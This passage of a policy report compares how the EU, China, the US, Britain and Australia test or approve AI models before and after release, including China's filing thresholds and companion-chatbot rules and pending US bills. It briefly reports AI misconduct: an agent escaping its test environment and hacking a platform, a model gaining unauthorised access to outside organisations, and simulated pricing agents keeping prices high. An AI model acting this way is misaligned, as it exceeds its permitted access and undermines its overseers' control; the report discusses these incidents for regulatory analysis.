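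By October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

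Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and an agent that escapes during testing may not be on any market. The case could therefore help settle how far the Act covers internal deployment. But it concerns sudden security failures and will do little to clarify what duties developers have to the public regarding slow effects.

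Staffing is another constraint. In 2025 the whole AI Office had somewhat more than 125 employees, and several of its units promote AI instead of supervising it. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has also sought outside contractors, including some to evaluate agents.

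A small office has to rely mainly on what developers send it. The Commission still describes technical discussions with developers as its preferred tool, which makes sense while both sides are learning what a good assessment looks like. But a regulator that can barely keep up with reports on weapons and cyberattacks is unlikely to ask for long studies of users that the Code doesn't clearly require.

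### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, covers societal risks more broadly. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

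The risks can come from a service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it, so even a simple feature counts if it could harm enough people. One example is the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

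The Commission worried that paying people to keep watching could be addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the new app, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok said the rewards were only for adults and that it limited how much people could earn by watching. On 24 April it voluntarily suspended the programme. In August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a replacement that would get around the withdrawal.

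The case took 105 days from the opening of proceedings, and the Commission never had to prove that anyone had become addicted. Proving that would have required months of research on users while the programme kept running. Because TikTok had a duty to assess the risk beforehand, the Commission could act on its apparent failure to do so, and the lack of evidence counted against the company instead of leaving the public at risk.

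A similar rule for AI would apply to features as well as models. A developer would have to consider the effects on users before it gave a chatbot a lasting memory or made it an always-on companion, even if the model stayed the same. The existing rule may already apply to some chatbots if they count as search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, and such access would address the lack of usage records under the Code.

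However, an assessment is useful only if it is honest and thorough. CDT cites an early analysis of the first reports under the Digital Services Act, which found that platforms focused on what their users post and paid too little attention to their own designs and algorithms. TikTok might have kept its rewards programme if it had written a plausible report in advance. The Commission also asked for TikTok's assessment only after the programme launched, because the Digital Services Act, like the AI Act, does not require a company to get permission before a launch.

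## China: assessments required before a public launch

China has an approval gate, meaning a company may not release a system until an authority has agreed. The requirement is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public.

### Who must file

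Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, explains that a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot, but a developer doesn't need to file for a model that only its own staff use.

A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, if it offers its own model. If its application only calls a model that has already completed filing, the company has the easier task of registering with the regulator's local office. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according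 to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Each product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

Approval times are harder to establish. The CAC's notices list successful filings, but not application dates or the number of refusals. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials themselves also question models, and that one company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt for no clear reason. It passed on the second, after a process that took months.

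### The test

In February 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document called TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document gave companies a clear standard for the assessment required by the 2023 measures. A national standard based on it took effect on November 1, 2025. The main thresholds are the same in both of CSET's English translations, each titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026).

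The provider first writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random and has people judge the model's answers. It then draws at least 1,000 again and checks the answers with software. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions on each | Examples |
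|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subverting state power; harming the national image; terrorism; pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright infringement; leaking trade secrets; monopolistic behaviour |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to physical or mental health; defamation; loss of privacy |
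| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | Gross inaccuracy; answers that don't help the user |

Two further sets, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

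The assessment also covers training data. People check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

The 90% pass rate is stricter than it sounds because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed bad answers. A sample of 1,000 is also large enough to enforce it, since a model with a true pass rate of 88% would pass on one such sample only about 3% of the time.

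The 90% requirement has a weakness because it applies only to the overall score. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 about harm to someone's physical or mental health. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those, and the model could answer all ten badly and lose only one percentage point.

The provider writes the questions and may do the grading, though it can hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, senior staff, including the company's legal representative, have to sign a report done in-house. This gives them a personal reason to take care, but it doesn't make the test independent. The national standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. Unless the provider keeps those questions out of the final test, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned them.

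Each answer is scored separately. This works for finding prohibited content, because a banned statement is a violation as soon as the model produces it, but it works poorly for slow and systemic harms. A companion chatbot can make someone dependent even if every answer passes. The list of risks includes monopolistic behaviour, yet the pricing agents that kept prices high in a simulated market would probably have passed, since each of their decisions looked sensible on its own.

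The standard also requires providers to monitor their services after release and repeat the assessment after an important update. If a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit how much time minors spend on it. The standard requires these safeguards but doesn't require providers to measure whether they work.

### Weapons, loss of control and society-wide harm

The 2024 document requires close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this duty is in the general provisions, which the assessment doesn't have to cover, and the main requirements of the national standard omit it.

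Chinese institutions have developed tests for these risks outside the filing system. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits beyond which development or release should stop. The laboratory then tested leading models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks too. Models have improved considerably since then, so the tests are now mainly useful as an example of what a Chinese assessment of severe harm could include.

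The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which experts prepared under the CAC's guidance and published in September 2025, covers more societal risks, including disruption of employment and dependence on human-like AI. However, it is guidance and sets no score that a service must reach.

Ethics review comes closer to a binding check. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), measures from March 2026 require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of high-risk AI work: human-machine systems that strongly affect emotions or health, models that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive uses. The first two categories could cover slow and systemic harms. But a company can skip the expert re-examination if it has already filed under the rules for algorithms or generative AI and that filing process included an ethics review. Outside experts may therefore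 never examine many public chatbots.

### Early scrutiny and political control

The Chinese system has strengths. Officials see a public service before most of its users do, and with more than 1,200 filings completed, the requirement is clearly applied in practice. Carvao sees a sound reason for early access, since enforcement after release may come too late. Because the thresholds are published, a small company also knows roughly what it has to achieve. Outsiders can learn less about some American developers' thresholds.

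Carvao objects that Chinese review mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. The question bank supports this. At least 400 of its 2,000 questions must concern the eight risks under "socialist core values". These risks include terrorism and violent content, but also criticism that would be lawful political speech in a democracy. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model censors such criticism, so a foreign regulator couldn't treat it as a safety score even with access to it.

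CSET questions whether authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Judging how demanding the assessments are would require the scores, the reasons filings were refused and a record of later failures, not just the number of filings.

### Rules for companion services

China's rules on human-like companion services directly address an effect that develops slowly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on December 27, 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final *Interim Measures* on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15.

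Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules for services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless they offer such interaction. Providers may not flatter users excessively or induce dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. They must also still meet the earlier filing requirements.

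A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial regulator before launch, when it adds companion features, and after new technology changes the service significantly. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to verify the assessment before they list the app.

The most interesting trigger for an assessment is reaching 100,000 users, because by then the company has records of how people use the service. The assessment must cover how many people use it, for how long and at what ages, along with complaints and the handling of users in crisis. Before launch, a company can only guess at most of this. A popular app might reach 100,000 users within weeks, too soon for some kinds of dependence to develop, but provincial regulators also review the reports every year.

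The information required in the assessments, such as hours of use and crisis records, doesn't show whether an ordinary user has become lonelier or sees friends less often.

The provider has other duties while people are using the service. If someone shows signs of dependence, it must display a pop-up saying that the content comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been on the service. If a user appears to be in danger, for example of suicide, it must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. It must let people leave the service easily, and it must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

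The final text is weaker than the draft in places. The draft published by the news site Huanqiu required the two-hour message to tell users to pause, while the final version requires it only to draw attention to the time. Even the stronger message would miss attachment that forms in short sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to a warm chatbot by talking to it for five to ten minutes a day, too briefly to trigger a two-hour reminder.

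Fines are low. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a far more serious threat to a company that depends on that service.

### The first months of the companion rules

The largest companies withdrew their companion features on or before the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its custom characters on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on July 15. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) describes the features as chatbots with a chosen personality, used for role-play or language practice, rather than agents that shop or book travel.

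*AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) reports that Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the withdrawals to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts more weight on money, reporting that companions earned little and that removing characters from Doubao barely affected how many people used it. The two explanations are compatible, since even a modest compliance cost can lead a company to drop a feature that makes no profit. Under both explanations, the withdrawals are weak evidence about how dangerous the features are.

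Many users looked for replacements. *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), a test of several apps by the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, describes users discussing how to move their characters' personalities to other services, some of which advertised to attract them. On one popular app, Xingye, a grey label identifying the character as AI was almost invisible against the background. After about ten exchanges, the app offered to reveal a character's secrets for roughly four yuan. Some apps had started checking identity documents, but some mainstream ones had not, and minors could still use them.

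These tests took place within days of the start date, so they may be weak evidence of how the rules will work in a year. An analyst quoted by 冯 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, said Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules, which is a sign of enforcement. 国家网信办 identified one companion service among the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October.

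Xue acknowledges that no one knows whether any of this reduces dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, not to real people. The survey gives researchers a reason to study the question, but it can't show whether AI caused this preference. A platform could test the reminders fairly cheaply by randomly assigning adults to different versions and asking them about their friendships some months later.

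The rules also don't specify how to measure dependence. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told 冯 that companies have no numerical standard for when a user has become dependent or needs human help. A company that sets a high threshold will interrupt fewer people and probably keep more paying customers. 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that supporting standards are still to come, along with a "sandbox" platform where companies can test their services.

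In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) want regulators to consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, and to require a risk test before launch. Identifying vulnerable users this way would help, because a lonely adult of 35 may be at greater risk than a sociable teenager. But companies would also have to collect very sensitive information about their users' mental state and prevent their own marketing departments from using it.

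## The United States, Britain and Australia: voluntary tests and bills to require them

Unlike China, the United States lets companies release AI models without seeking permission. The federal government tests leading models before release, but only if their developers agree. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed bills to require some form of testing, but none had become law by early December 2026.

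### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests commercial AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for making information about the tests public, and they left out some leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

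Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

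This is better access than most outside testers get. But the tests concern national security, and developers don't have to take part. The agreements also let CAISI assess models after release, which is when slow effects appear. NIST describes that work in terms of capabilities, security and international competition, not effects on users or jobs.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The arrangement covers only cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

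A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The government helps choose the trusted partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order also rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

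An earlier draft had a 90-day review window, according to Tom's Hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump withdrew the draft in May, partly because he thought the review was too long. The agencies finished the framework by their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this came only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

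Keeping a cyber benchmark secret makes sense because a developer could train on published questions and an attacker could learn from them. But it also means that nobody outside the arrangement can tell how demanding the benchmark is. China publishes the pass marks for its assessment, so its system is more open in this one respect.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). It may already have become one informally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

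In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it centres on internal controls and independent audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and that control standards and board reviews have dates in January.

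Outside auditors would be a real addition, though "morally binding" presumably means no court can enforce the promise. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, had urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. They objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

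### The bills in Congress

Three bills with published texts show how differently legislators understand compulsory testing. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Secure AI Act, S. 5061) on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The table also includes a fourth proposal, which Senate leaders were negotiating in September and which had no published text at the time.

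| | Risk Evaluation Act | Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Loss of control; weaponisation; threats to infrastructure; scheming; erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Threats to national security, national economic security, and public health or safety | Single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats |
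| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | High performance on tasks that pose a serious risk | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for the biggest companies | The most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA; infrastructure operators can also run tests | The developer, with licensed private verifiers checking its work | In dispute |
| Days before release | None stated | At least 21 | None stated | Not published |
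| Power to block | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No approval needed; daily fines for withholding access | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, with a right to challenge it in court |
| Developer's duties after release | None specific to released models | None; incident reports are voluntary | Incident reports within 72 hours; a verifier's report at least every six months | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request |

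The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the EU threshold but would fall outside both US bills that count operations.

### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would test

The Risk Evaluation Act's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Energy Department would have to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause such incidents. On paper, this goes further than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a developer leave out risks that don't depend on advanced capabilities.

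It is much less clear how the department would do this. The methods listed in the bill, such as red-teaming and blind model evaluations, suit testing for risks from weapons and loss of control, but they would not show whether firms will hire fewer beginners. The bill also calls for assessing the likelihood of harm "for a given advanced AI system", which is a poor approach when several similar models could each eliminate the same jobs. A lawyer could also argue that the word "and" in the definition means an incident must erode all three things at once.

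Another part of the bill might do more to detect slow effects. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an evaluation of whether AI could threaten competition in labour markets or undermine civil liberties. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year until the programme ended after seven years. Repeated assessments could track the effects of many models as adoption grows.

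The bill would bar a developer from releasing an advanced system unless it took part in the programme and handed over requested material, which could include the model's weights and training data. The minimum fine is $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require any particular test result, so a developer that cooperated could release its model however badly it performed.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

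### Access without approval in Warner's bill

The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes the Secure AI Act as creating a mandatory testing environment for the most advanced models, but the bill's text makes only access mandatory. A developer must give the NSA the model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The NSA then shares guidance "to inform voluntary vendor actions".

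The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the release doesn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements about the results. A developer could learn on day 20 that its model can break into the software that runs power stations and lawfully release it the next day, though the government would at least know beforehand what the model could do.

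Two features of Warner's bill are worth keeping. First, it defines the covered models by what they can do, using tests that a board within NIST would update, so low computing power would not exempt a small but dangerous model. Second, it would let operators of critical infrastructure test an unreleased model's effects on their own computer systems. This involves some of the people a release would affect and examines a whole system instead of the model alone, but only for security. The bill uses "national economic security" to help decide which models it covers, but it doesn't require anyone to study employment.

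### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would mostly have companies tested, rather than individual models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether a developer's policies, monitoring and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable judgement no longer held. In the meantime, the developer could release new models as long as it published its risk assessments by the day of each release.

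If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days by provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.

This power depends on a definition of catastrophic risk that excludes slow effects. The risk must arise from "a single incident" involving weapons, an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides over two years, each would be a separate incident, and the deaths would not be counted together.

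The standard for acceptable risk is also lopsided, because a model's expected benefits need only outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could count the jobs and income its model might create as benefits, but nobody would have to count the jobs it might eliminate.

In June the sponsors published a broader draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which focused on model safety and effects on the workforce, according to Roll Call. The July bill supplied the text for only one part of that draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports, and has no provisions on the workforce.

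### Stronger drafts and stalled talks

In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the government could block certain unsafe models and that the bill would override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

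According to Hashim and colleagues, three newer proposals go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require models to be approved before release, much as medicines are. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a company could release several generations of models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

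These proposals have almost no time left in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will have to be introduced again. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form by January.

### State laws

The states have moved faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new leading model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths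 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The states' less prominent laws matter more for slow effects. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York requires similar crisis procedures and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional.

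These laws apply to products people use every day, however much computing power went into the model. But they mostly prescribe safeguards without requiring anyone to check whether those safeguards work. The three-hour reminders are even less likely than China's two-hour ones to reach someone who becomes attached through short daily chats. California's yearly reports will be useful, but they will count only crisis referrals.

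Among the federal measures, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly calls for evidence about labour markets. A separate bill that Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. Such monitoring after release probably suits the problem better than testing any one model, though employers may not know, or may not want to admit, why a job disappeared. No federal proposal described here would require a developer to follow users for months before or after a release.

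### Delay and lost competitiveness

The most common objection to compulsory testing is that it would slow American companies but not their rivals. The executive order's opening section includes a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Delaying a better model can also do harm, for example if it would have helped hospitals or found software flaws before attackers did.

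How long a review delays a release depends on when the review starts. METR published summaries of Anthropic's Mythos models when they were released on June 9, September 1 and November 9, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. A 90-day review that began only when a model was finished would have lasted longer than either interval. But METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 47 days before its release. If the NSA had received that snapshot at the same time, a 21-day or 30-day review could have ended before Anthropic was ready to release the model. The final version might have differed from the snapshot, so the NSA would have needed to check any changes.

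Chinese companies already have to complete an assessment before a public launch, which weakens the argument that short reviews would put American developers at a disadvantage. Competition with China is a stronger argument against long reviews, because a six-month trial before every release would put an American developer two or three models behind.

### Large companies and the rules they help write

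Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The bills deal with this unevenly. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If an audit cost $5 million, three audits would cost at most 1.5% of that spending, which these developers could probably afford.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is harsher. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a start-up that adapted a very large open-weight model could face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day as the company that trained it. Exempting small developers whose changes add no dangerous abilities would fix most of this problem.

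Large companies may also influence the tests. Warner's board would include experts from AI developers, who know the technology best but whose employers have an interest in the outcome. Members would have to disclose such interests and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding.

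Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which weakens their incentive to be strict. Direct government testing would avoid the payment problem, but the current voluntary system could also allow favouritism, because officials help choose which companies get early access to a powerful model.

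### Authority and staff

A president cannot order companies to get a licence for their models without a basis in law. Executive Order 14409 doesn't claim one, and CAISI works through agreements. The bills would create a legal basis for compulsory testing by giving an agency the power to require it.

Developers might even benefit from a statute. If officials now use informal pressure to hold back releases, a company has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the developer could challenge it in court.

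A legal power is of little use without people to exercise it, and the number of testers needed depends mostly on how many models a rule covers. Suppose six developers each release five covered models a year, and each model gets a 21-day review. Testers would have an average of about 1.7 models to examine at any time (30 × 21 / 365). If the rule covered 300 models a year, they would have about 17.

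CAISI's 40 or more evaluations suggest that the smaller workload is manageable, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department could also draw on its national laboratories, which have supercomputers and experts on nuclear weapons. Studies of users or labour markets would need different staff, such as psychologists, statisticians and economists, and would take longer than any of the federal proposals allow.

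Private verifiers could add capacity, but they would have to be established first. The main duty in the FRONTIER Act is for the largest developers to hire a verifier, but it would begin only a year after the government licenses one with room for a client. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty would not take effect.

### Australia's retreat from compulsory guardrails

Australia came close to adopting a broader rule. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. They would also have needed a compliance assessment, which an independent body or the government could have carried out. The criteria for high risk included harm to the economy and society as well as to individuals, so the rule could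 have covered systemic risks that the main US bills leave out.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Such institutes can test models, but without a law requiring access, they can test unreleased ones only if developers agree.

### Britain and access to foreign models

Britain has the most experience with that dependence. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading models by voluntary agreement since 2023. Its researchers have also gone beyond capability tests, and several worked on the month-long trial in which people grew attached to a warm chatbot. But the trial used an open model that was already public, so it could not affect any release.

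The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On December 6, 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from the intelligence service MI6 and the prime minister.

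Reynolds argued that developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their newest models if it legislated alone. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

He has a point about leverage. Britain has about 70 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million, so a developer would lose less by leaving Britain. Even the EU sometimes gets products late. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public there in May 2024, ten months after opening it in the United States and Britain. British law also could not stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model or publishing its weights elsewhere.

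But the risk of losing access depends on what the law would require. The main developers still offer their models in the EU, where the law requires them to evaluate those models and they can be fined if they don't. If Britain accepted the report that a developer already prepares for the EU's AI Office, complying would take very little extra work. Requiring 90 days of separate British tests would be far more likely to make companies delay their launches in Britain or not launch there at all.

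Reynolds's argument also applies mainly to sudden catastrophes, which can start in any country. When a British teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot, or a British hospital loses skilled staff, the harm occurs in Britain, where the government can collect evidence and set conditions for the product's use. Britain's Online Safety Act already does something similar by requiring many foreign websites and apps to assess risks to their users before making significant changes. Some small services have blocked British visitors because of it, but the largest have stayed.

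## Drug approval and bank stress tests as models for AI

Proposals for compulsory AI testing often borrow from closely regulated industries. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would have officials approve models much as they approve medicines. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wants financial regulators to stress-test the financial system for shocks caused by AI. Medicines regulators examine a single product before anyone can sell it, while bank supervisors check whether banks would survive a hypothetical crisis.

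### How a medicine gets approved

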